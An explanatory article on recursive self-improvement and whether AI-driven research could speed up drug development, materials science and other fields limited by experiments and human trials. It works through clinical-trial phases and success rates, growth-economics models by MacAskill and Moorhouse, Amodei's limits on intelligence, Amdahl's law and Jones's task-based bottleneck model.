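# Recursive self-improvement and the speed of science: what faster AI research can and cannot do about experiments and human trials

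## What is recursive self-improvement, and how is a scientific result validated?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. In its full form, the process needs no human researchers. It matters outside the AI industry because software that can do AI research may also be able to do research in mathematics, materials science or medicine. In most of those fields, a result counts for little until it has been validated. Validation means checking a prediction or design against the physical world, including human bodies, before relying on it.

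In drug design, software can propose a candidate long before anyone knows whether it works in people. Isomorphic Labs is a London company that grew out of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！*, an enthusiastic article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), relays an account of the company's first five years by its president, Max Jaderberg. By that account, the company's software searches roughly 10^60 possible small molecules and finds refined candidates within days, while conventional screening takes months or years to test a library of 100,000 to a billion compounds. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive results from preclinical tests, which come before any human takes a drug, but its first medicines had not yet reached human trials.

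Generate:Biomedicines, another company that designs drugs with AI, is further along. It used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would take only every six months, and has moved it into Phase III, the last and largest round of tests before approval. According to FLCube's *Generate GB-0895 Asthma Phase III Trials to Enroll 1,600 Patients*, the two trials will enrol 1,600 people. Researchers will count serious asthma attacks over 52 weeks, so they must follow each patient for a year, however quickly AI optimised the antibody.

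### Three degrees of recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design an even better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

People who talk about recursive self-improvement may mean anything from a helpful program to Good's machine. At the assistance stage, human researchers choose the question, plan the work and do much of it, while AI writes pieces of code or finds earlier results. In directed research, AI writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results, while humans decide what to investigate and whether to believe the findings. In the full form, an AI system designs and develops its successor alone. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes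 the Claude models, reserves the term for this full form and adds, "We are not there yet." Other writers apply it to the whole loop, including the stages in which people still take part.

Anthropic describes how its engineers gain responsibility. A newcomer gets a specific fault to fix, such as a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. AI that handles the newcomer's job is an assistant, and AI that can take a goal and find its own method is doing directed research. Full recursive self-improvement also requires AI to do the senior job of choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic still sees large gaps there, although Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026.

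Every degree of recursive self-improvement involves a feedback loop. Even a model that saves its developers some time helps them finish the next model sooner, and the next model saves them more. The degrees differ in how much of the loop has to wait for people. With assistance, nearly every step does. In directed research, the loop waits for people to choose the problem and judge the results. In the full form, no step has to wait for people.

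### From a molecule to an approved drug

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists or software search for a compound that acts on the target, then improve it until it is potent, dissolves well enough to reach the right tissue and shows no obvious toxicity. Industry estimates for this work and the preclinical tests together are commonly three to six years.

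Researchers test the compound on cells first and then on animals, and no human takes it at either stage. In the cell tests, they add it to cell lines, which are cells that keep growing in a dish, or to organoids, small clumps of tissue that reproduce some features of an organ, to see whether it changes the biology in question and whether it harms healthy cells. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of very early human studies, lists cell lines and organoids as preclinical methods, alongside organ-on-a-chip devices and animal testing. Animal tests can show where the drug goes in a whole body, how long it stays there and what dose does damage, which tests on cells in a dish cannot.

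Few treatments tested in animals reach patients. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, followed up 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. Of these, 251 (20%) showed evidence of progress to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among them, the reviewers found 83 drug therapies whose regulatory outcome they could classify. Three were new drugs that won approval for the use tested in animals, and another four did so with caveats. A further 29 were approved, but for a different condition. Acute injury has long been a difficult field for drug developers, so treatments for other diseases may well succeed more often.

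Before the first human dose in the United States, the developer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing its animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research.

Human testing then runs through three phases. The table uses the FDA's figures for the number of people in each phase and how long it lasts. For the share of drugs that pass, it gives both the FDA's undated, round figures and newer ones for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. Norstella owns Citeline, a firm that tracks drug programmes.

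| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length | Share passing, FDA | Share passing, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% | 47% |
| Phase II | Are there signs that it works in patients, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it benefit a defined group of patients, and is it safe over longer use? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 55% |
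| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new participants | Roughly 8–12 months | No separate figure | 92% |

Phase I volunteers are usually healthy, though cancer drugs are first tested in people who have that cancer. Researchers raise the dose in steps and watch how the body handles the drug. Phase II tests the drug in patients with the disease. The FDA notes that these trials are generally too small to show whether a drug is beneficial; developers use them to collect more safety data and to design the next phase. Phase III has to demonstrate the benefit. It also supplies most of the safety data, because a side effect that affects one person in 500 will probably not appear among 80 volunteers, and a harm that takes two years to develop cannot appear in a six-month trial.

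The developer then files for approval. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the FDA reviews the evidence, which traditionally includes two large controlled trials. The agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, but for most new drugs that period begins only after a 60-day check of the filing. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, reports that the FDA approves around 50 drugs a year. After approval, monitoring continues with several thousand patients in what the agency calls Phase 4.

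Multiplying Norstella's pass rates gives the odds that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, 470 go on to Phase II, about 132 to Phase III and about 72 to a regulatory filing, and about 67 reach the market, which is 6.7%, or one in fifteen. The FDA's percentages give a similar total, between 6% and 7%, but Norstella's figures show far more drugs failing in Phase I and far fewer in Phase III. Part of the Phase III gap may come from a difference in definitions, since the FDA's next phase begins only after approval, so its Phase III figure would include drugs that fail at regulatory review.

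The odds of approval used to be better. An analysis from 2014, cited in a Citeline white paper (Chancellor, 2024), put the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 10.4%, the source of the widely cited "one in ten". The steepest fall has been in Phase I, which more than 75% of drugs passed in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% passed in the most recent three-year period. Norstella attributes the overall decline partly to harder biology, as companies move into diseases that nobody has treated well, and partly to competition, which can lead a company to drop a drug that works because a rival's works better or will arrive sooner. These percentages therefore measure how many programmes continue rather than how many drugs are safe and effective.

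The FDA's ranges for the three phases add up to between two and seven years, but a whole programme usually takes longer. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. Brian O'Dwyer, who heads IQVIA's trials business, writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that the median fell from a peak of 10 years in 2022 to 9.7 in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, then returned to 10. Because the median rose by more than a year between 2024 and 2025, it probably depends a good deal on which drugs happen to finish, so the general level of nine or ten years is a better guide than the 2025 figure alone.

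Finding patients takes up some of that time. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Programmes also stand idle between one trial and the next while companies study results, find money and prepare sites, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these intervals had grown by three months. (IQVIA sells services that are supposed to shorten such delays, so it has a reason to draw attention to them.)

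### Control groups and endpoints

Most large trials compare patients who get the new drug with a control group that gets the standard treatment or a placebo, a dummy version with no active ingredient. Suppose people who had three asthma attacks a year have only two while taking a new antibody. The antibody may have helped. But the winter may have been mild, and people tend to join trials when their illness is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway. If the control group also goes from three attacks to two, the antibody probably did nothing.

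The comparison works only if the groups are alike at the start. Researchers therefore assign patients at random, which tends to balance age, severity and unrecorded differences. Antidote's *Clinical trial phases*, a guide for prospective volunteers, explains that Phase II trials typically randomise patients and that most are also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers know who is in which group. Blinding keeps hopes and expectations from biasing the results. Placebos are rare in Phase II cancer trials, where the control patients usually need a real treatment.

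An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, such as death, a broken bone or the size of a tumour. Researchers name the main endpoint before the trial starts so that they cannot later choose whichever measurement came out well. In the GB-0895 trials, the main endpoint is the number of clinically significant asthma attacks over 52 weeks.

Some outcomes take a long time to appear. Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures, but most patients will not break a bone in any given year, so a trial that counts fractures has to follow thousands of people for several years. A scan can detect a change in bone density much sooner. Bone density is then a surrogate endpoint, an earlier and easier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It is useful only to the extent that a drug which raises density also prevents fractures, and researchers have to establish that link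 separately. Companies also use surrogates to decide which drugs to abandon. Norstella thinks this explains part of the fall in Phase I pass rates, because a blood test or other biological marker can show early that a drug is not having the intended effect, and the company stops before paying for a larger trial.

### New materials and devices

A new material goes through a comparable series of checks, usually without human subjects. If a computer model predicts that a compound will make a good solar cell, chemists first have to synthesise it, which shows whether it can be made in a pure enough form to study. They then use X-ray diffraction to check whether its atoms are arranged as predicted. The candidate can fail at this stage because the chemists have made a different compound. Other instruments measure how well the material absorbs light and carries charge.

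If the measurements hold up, engineers build a prototype, often a cell no bigger than a fingernail, and test whether the material still works in contact with electrodes, glass and glue. Scale-up then tests whether a factory can coat panels thousands of times larger, evenly and at a price buyers will pay. These stages have no standard lengths. A synthesis may take an afternoon or months of failed attempts, and scale-up commonly takes years. Pass rates are also hard to find, because no law requires companies to register their attempts at new solar cells.

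The last step is certification. Under the main international standard for solar panels, a test laboratory keeps some panels at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and puts others through 200 temperature cycles between −40°C and 85°C. Buyers want to know whether a panel will last 25 years on a roof. The heat and humidity test is a proxy for those years, much as bone density is for fractures, and it has the same weakness, because a panel may fail outdoors in a way that heat and humidity don't cause. Tests for other products differ. Aircraft parts undergo repeated loading until they crack, and many medical implants need clinical trials.

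## Why would self-improving AI speed up the other sciences?

People who expect AI to transform science argue that research as a whole moves slowly because the world has only about ten million researchers and good ideas are scarce. If AI ended that shortage, it could cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields. Proponents accept that a 1,000-hour heat test on a solar panel would still take 1,000 hours, even if AI designed the panel.

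### The argument in four steps

1. **AI systems take over AI research.** Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI to automate this job before most others. The work happens almost entirely on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies understand the work and have a great deal to gain. The step holds only if AI can do the whole job, including the choice of problems, where Anthropic still sees large gaps.

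2. **Research labour becomes abundant and more capable.** A company that has one expert-level AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. By the estimate of Chan and colleagues, a single leading developer's present computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The copies would then help to build better and cheaper successors. This assumes that an expert-level system costs about as much to run as today's systems do, and that improvements do not dry up once researchers have found the easy ones.

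3. **Companies turn this labour to other fields.** Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the reason for the order. AI research needs no robots and no human volunteers, so AI can master it first and take on robotics and biology afterwards. Here the assumption is that skill at AI research carries over to other subjects.

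4. **Discovery rises with research effort.** This is true of a field only to the extent that a shortage of thinking is what holds it back.

The third step is less certain than it seems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce everything else of economic value. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving AI while its usefulness to biologists grew slowly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this division is a simplification, since mathematics and programming would probably benefit along with AI research, and gains might later spread further.

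AI systems may improve at AI research sooner than at biology, partly because of how they learn. An AI agent can change a piece of training code, run it, see whether the result improved and try again. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, an AI system may have to learn from feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive. Experiments could therefore delay the development of an AI system that excels at biology, as well as the research it would later do.

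The fourth step has had less attention than the first two. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), staff at the research institute Epoch AI complain that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems generally superior to humans might not speed up technology much, because someone still has to run the experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and satisfy regulators. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark has a similar worry. He expects bottlenecks where the fast digital world meets the slow physical one, such as in drug trials.

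### How much research would a century of progress take?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify the fourth step in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by asking what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. If that had happened from 1925 onwards, people would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

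Adding researchers does not raise progress in proportion, for two reasons. First, people find the easy ideas early, so each further advance takes more work. Economists call this "fishing out." Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold, yet technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Second, people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes." Because of this, a hundred times as many researchers might do only about thirty times as much useful work in a year.

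MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4

*A* is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 captures stepping on toes. The exponent −2.4 captures fishing out. Once technology has doubled, the same research effort yields a percentage improvement only about a fifth as large.

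With these exponents, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, technology improves by 1.25% a year. A century at that pace multiplies *A* by about 3.5. To do it in a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast, and the sum has two parts:

- Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to raise the rate of progress tenfold at once.
- It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the world is now using up easy ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years that is a factor of about 29.

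Multiplying these gives a little over 600. Because a workforce can't grow 21-fold all at once, MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate a smooth path, on which research effort has to double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade.

They then estimate how much research effort AI could supply. Their decade starts at what they call parity, when AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers. They think parity is likely within two decades, though progress might lag a few years behind it. When they wrote in March 2025, better algorithms and larger training runs together gave at least a tenfold gain each year, and the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold, so AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year.

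They cut this sharply in their conservative case, where training runs stop growing because electricity runs short, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity to run models doubles each year. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would yield more than 300 years of progress.

| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
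| Needed for a century of progress, if thinking is all that counts | 600- to 1,000-fold |
| Needed with an allowance for experiments and equipment | about 10,000-fold |
| Supplied in the conservative case | about 10 million-fold |
| Supplied in the aggressive case | about 100 trillion-fold |

One passage of the paper gives ten billion-fold for the conservative case, but the detailed calculation uses ten million. Solving the equation in continuous time gives slightly less favorable results: a century of progress requires about 2,700-fold growth along a smooth path, and the conservative case yields around 280 years of progress. Supply is still several thousand times the requirement.

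Only the aggressive case includes the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. The loop strengthens the argument by bringing parity sooner and making research effort grow faster afterwards, but MacAskill and Moorhouse project a century of progress in a decade even without it. Their projection does require parity, which AI systems won't reach if they remain unable to do some large part of a researcher's thinking.

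Economists who include the loop get more dramatic results. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and extra output pays for further research. In a simple simulation where all software research is automated but only 5% of research elsewhere is, growth becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the simulation is better evidence about direction than about dates. It shows how modest automation outside software could matter a good deal when sectors reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

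The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation is how far it extrapolates. Their exponents come from a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold, and they apply them to a ten-million-fold rise. Nobody has seen how much another nine million researchers add when a million are already working on the same problems with the same equipment.

### What if experiments hold everything up?

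MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves raise the objection that their equation treats progress as if it depended only on thinking, whereas research also needs laboratories, manual work and time. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, and some, such as drug trials, are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several replies to this objection.

Their first argument is that progress is an average over many fields. The world might still get its century of progress without any advances in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This may be right about the average, but it doesn't help someone waiting for an asthma drug. Epoch AI similarly points out that a large rise in total output would not tell anyone when a particular technology will arrive. Averages can also mislead because a sector that becomes very productive tends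 to shrink as a share of the economy. American farming, for example, now accounts for less than 1% of national output. Rapid progress in a few digital fields might likewise eventually count for little in the total.

They also expect far better experiments. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing each experiment and learning as much as possible from the data. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, first with human workers directed by AI and later with robots. This seems the soundest of the replies. Researchers do run many experiments that turn out to be redundant, badly controlled or too small to settle anything, and better planning could eliminate a lot of them. But it cannot eliminate the experiments a question requires or make them finish sooner.

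Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this could happen in synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how a body absorbs and clears a drug. But scientists have to validate a simulation, and where they understand a system poorly, that may require the same experiments the simulation was supposed to replace.

AI systems that do research could also speed up other sciences because they could be expert in many fields at once and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. This would provide more and better thinking, but it is unclear how much that thinking could achieve without new data.

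MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some drag on research will remain, so they raise the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The tenfold adjustment comes from a second version of their equation, in which research effort combines thinking with physical inputs. They give thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research. If laboratories and equipment do not grow, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the annual growth afterwards 57% instead of 40%. Over a decade, these two changes multiply the requirement by about twelve, though they use ten.

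The result depends on how the formula combines thinking and equipment. It assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking grew ten-million-fold and every laboratory stayed the same, calculated research effort would still grow about 80,000-fold. That seems implausible for drug development, where a company with unlimited advice would still be limited by its number of trial sites.

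In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version of their calculation. It assumes that AI researchers first do the work they can divide among themselves, so more and more of what remains has to happen in sequence. Every tenfold increase in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten million-fold increase lifts productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is more than tenfold. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which amounts to some 70 years of progress. Including "fishing out", the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find, would lower the figure again. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) examines such bottlenecks in more detail, and in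 some models they cap what extra thinking can achieve.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

The average speed of science could rise without any progress in medicine, so we need a separate argument for biology. Dario Amodei offers one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he is also a former biologist.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. He proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much faster does a task get done when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays the same? The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He lists five things that would still limit it:

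- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide when they divide, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. A vast increase in computing power extends a forecast of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly.
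- People impose constraints, through laws, through the rules for clinical trials and through reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

All but the last of these limits may loosen with time. AI might learn from cells in a dish what now takes an animal study, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects these limits to slow AI at first, and AI to get around many of them gradually. He also thinks AI will probably improve itself, but that this will matter less to other sciences than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit their progress.

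He is nevertheless optimistic about biology, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of it. By his estimate about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Amodei believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or faster, and he gives three reasons:

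- A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck or lengthy searching.
- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.

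He adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at the same time. He forecasts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Clinical trials do not change this forecast, because he expects them to go faster for drugs that work very well.

Amodei expects only a tenfold speed-up. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both mean a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. His view makes sense if AI can increase throughput, the number of projects that finish each year, more than it can reduce latency, the time a single project takes from start to finish. Suppose a discovery needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. AI might run a thousand such projects side by side, but however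 intelligent it is, it can't finish any of them in less than two and a half years. Ten years would therefore leave room for four generations of discoveries, each building on the one before, while one year would be too short for even one.

The example also shows how Amodei's forecast could fail. If biology needs long chains of dependent steps, or if most rounds take three years instead of six months, the number of generations in a decade falls below one, and running more projects at once does not raise it. Choosing experiments better might cut five rounds to three, and Amodei expects AI to help with that. Nobody has measured how many rounds are necessary.

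### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

Amodei's second reason matters most, because it is the only direct claim that thinking was what was missing. Even CRISPR, a favourable example, supports it only in part. In 1987 researchers in Osaka noticed strange repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium and did not know what they were for. In 2005 three groups found that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could make the comparison because genome databases, tiny in 1987, had grown enormously. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria against viruses, and in 2012 biochemists showed how to direct one of its proteins to cut DNA at a chosen place.

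Part of the 25 years went into collecting data and running experiments. Another part looks like neglect, because several journals turned down the paper by Francisco Mojica, who led one of the 2005 groups. More researchers, human or artificial, might well have shortened that part.

A biologist in 1987 had no way of telling that the CRISPR repeats would lead to gene editing and change medicine. They were one of thousands of unexplained observations, most of which led nowhere interesting. The path to gene editing looks short, and the whole delay avoidable, because we now know the answer. A large AI workforce could have thought hard about all of these observations, but it would still have needed laboratories to find out which deserved more attention.

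Amodei also draws his examples from successes. There is little record of ideas that seemed just as clever but failed, and without them nobody can work out how often clever ideas succeed. If one promising idea in three succeeds, many more ideas will lead to many more discoveries, but if only one in 300 does, laboratories will mostly test ideas that fail, unless AI is also much better at predicting which ones will work. Epoch AI's case for technological foresight has the same weakness. Its examples include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket got to space. Epoch AI's staff acknowledge that they picked their examples to make the point, and that a full list of failed predictions might make foresight look much less reliable.

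The other two reasons are open to similar objections. A scientist who makes several great discoveries may be exceptionally able, but the first one also brings better students, more money and easier access to journals. Small projects vastly outnumber large ones, so they would supply many of the successes even if each had a poor chance.

Researchers could test the claim more fairly by training an AI system only on what biologists had published by, say, 1990, and asking it to rank the most promising leads. They could then count how many of its top hundred later led to useful results and how many did not. The test would also show whether the system could have recognised CRISPR's importance from the evidence then available.

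AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for Amodei's argument than CRISPR because it doesn't depend on a guess about what someone might have thought of sooner. It succeeded where decades of physical modelling had fallen short, and researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured one at a time over about half a century.

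## How much can intelligence speed up research when some steps cannot be hurried?

Suppose a research project takes ten months. The team spends five of them thinking (reading, planning and analysing results) and the other five running an experiment. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take five months, so even the cleverest AI could only double its speed. Making the thinking ten times faster would achieve most of that gain, cutting the project to five and a half months.

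Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the answer can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if the steps that AI can hurry take up at least 90% of the time.

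Suppose a drug spends four years in design and preclinical tests and ten in human trials, for a total of 14 years, excluding regulatory review. If AI made everything before the trials instant, the total would fall to ten years, making development 1.4 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials would save five years instead of four, even if the earlier work went no faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay as they are. A real laboratory would put the money it saved on thinking into more experiments, and AI might take over some of the slow steps. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has a model that allows for both.

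### Research as a long list of tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from an outcome that people want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer. Improving it takes many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, and "machines" here includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three quantities determine how much AI helps:

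- the share of tasks it can perform
- how good it is at those tasks, for what it costs
- the bottleneck parameter θ, a number for how badly slow tasks hold back the rest

The formula that connects tasks to progress is

rate of progress = ζ × *Z*^φ × (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

*Z* is the outcome, *r* is the amount of work done on a task, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as the outcome improves. The formula raises the output of each task to the power θ, averages the results over all tasks, then undoes the power. This gives a kind of average of the task outputs, and θ determines which kind.

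The choice of average matters a great deal when one task's output is much higher than another's. The table shows this for two equally important tasks, where the first has an output of 1 and the second keeps improving.

| Average | θ | Outputs 1 and 4 | Outputs 1 and 100 | Outputs 1 and 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 500,000.5 |
| Geometric | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
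| Harmonic | −1 | 1.6 | 1.98 | just under 2 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, half the sum of the two numbers. The geometric mean is the square root of their product. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. For outputs of 1 and 4, the reciprocals are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, so the harmonic mean is 1/0.625, or 1.6.

The harmonic mean has a ceiling because the reciprocal of a huge number is almost zero. Once the second task is so fast that it takes almost no time, only the first limits the overall speed. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, so it is the θ = −1 case of Jones's formula. Any θ below zero produces a ceiling. There is no ceiling when θ is zero or above, although the geometric mean (θ = 0) still rises slowly.

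Economists often report the same property as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when prices change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, gives this elasticity as 1/(1 − θ), so it is 0.5 when θ = −1. At that value, if the price of machine work fell by half relative to human work, a laboratory would use only about 40% more machine work per researcher.

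### What would infinite intelligence achieve?

For his main examples, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and people for the other two-thirds, roughly as in American statistics. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be (2/3)^−2, or 2.25, times as fast.

The square comes from two separate gains. With θ at −1 and the budget sensibly divided, tasks that take a third of the spending also account for a third of the delay. Removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also no longer has to spend anything on machines, so it can put its whole budget into human work and buy 1.5 times as much. Together, the two gains make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

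Infinitely productive machines would speed up progress only a little more than machines with large but finite improvements. By the same formula, machines ten times as productive would raise the rate of progress 1.68-fold, and machines a hundred times as productive would raise it about twofold.

Much of the machine budget pays for telescopes, buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, it removes a sixth of the drag instead of a third, and the ceiling drops to (5/6)^−2, or 1.44. Jones points out that small accelerations add up. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards about 15-fold over 150 years. At 1.44 times that rate, or 2.6% a year, they grow nearly 50-fold.

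The gains can be much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Suppose it takes over a quarter of human tasks and is infinitely good at everything it does. People still do three-quarters of their former tasks, so the remaining drag is 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, and the ceiling is (1/2)^−2 = 4. If AI takes over 90%, the remaining drag is 1/10 × 2/3, or one-fifteenth, and the ceiling is 15^2 = 225.

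The next table extends the calculation to other values of θ. As bottlenecks weaken, the ceiling rises very fast.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if θ = −1 | Ceiling if θ = −0.5 | Ceiling if θ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 | 729 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 | 11 million |

Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a speed-up of about ten times. With θ at −1, the ceiling on the speed-up reaches ten when the remaining drag falls to 1/√10, or 0.316. Since human tasks cause two-thirds of the drag at the start, people can keep at most 47% of them. AI therefore has to take over at least 53%, and at exactly that share it would need to be infinitely productive. Automating more tasks greatly lowers the productivity required. According to Jones, machines need to become roughly 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60%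 of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

Automation without better machines also has a limited effect. Suppose machines do half of all tasks today. If they took over the rest without becoming more productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. In the past, automation and better machines seem to have usually come together. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary study of the American economy by Charles Jones (a different economist) and Christopher Tonetti, found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automation came from giving tasks to machines that were improving quickly.

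AI can take over more of a field's work when more of that work happens on computers. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) contrasts software with drugs and computer chips. In software, an AI system can propose and test ideas thousands of times without touching the physical world, while testing drugs and chips requires physical processes. Jones likewise expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps modest ones in drug development. He leaves it to others to measure what share of each field's tasks can be automated.

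### Which of these gains reach a patient waiting for a drug?

The ceilings above are probably too high for medicine. The figure of 225 assumes that every machine task becomes infinitely productive, including the ones that microscopes and buildings perform. If AI cannot improve half of the machine budget, the ceiling is about 18 when 90% of human work is automated and 36 when all of it is.

The second gain is also doubtful, because it requires that money can buy more of whatever remains slow. Extra money can pay for more trials, but it can't shorten a 52-week trial. For someone waiting for a particular drug, only the first gain matters, so the ceilings fall from 2.25, 4 and 225 to 1.5, 2 and 15. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 85% of human tasks. These figures still assume that each step's share of the budget equals its share of the time, but a year of follow-up may cost little.

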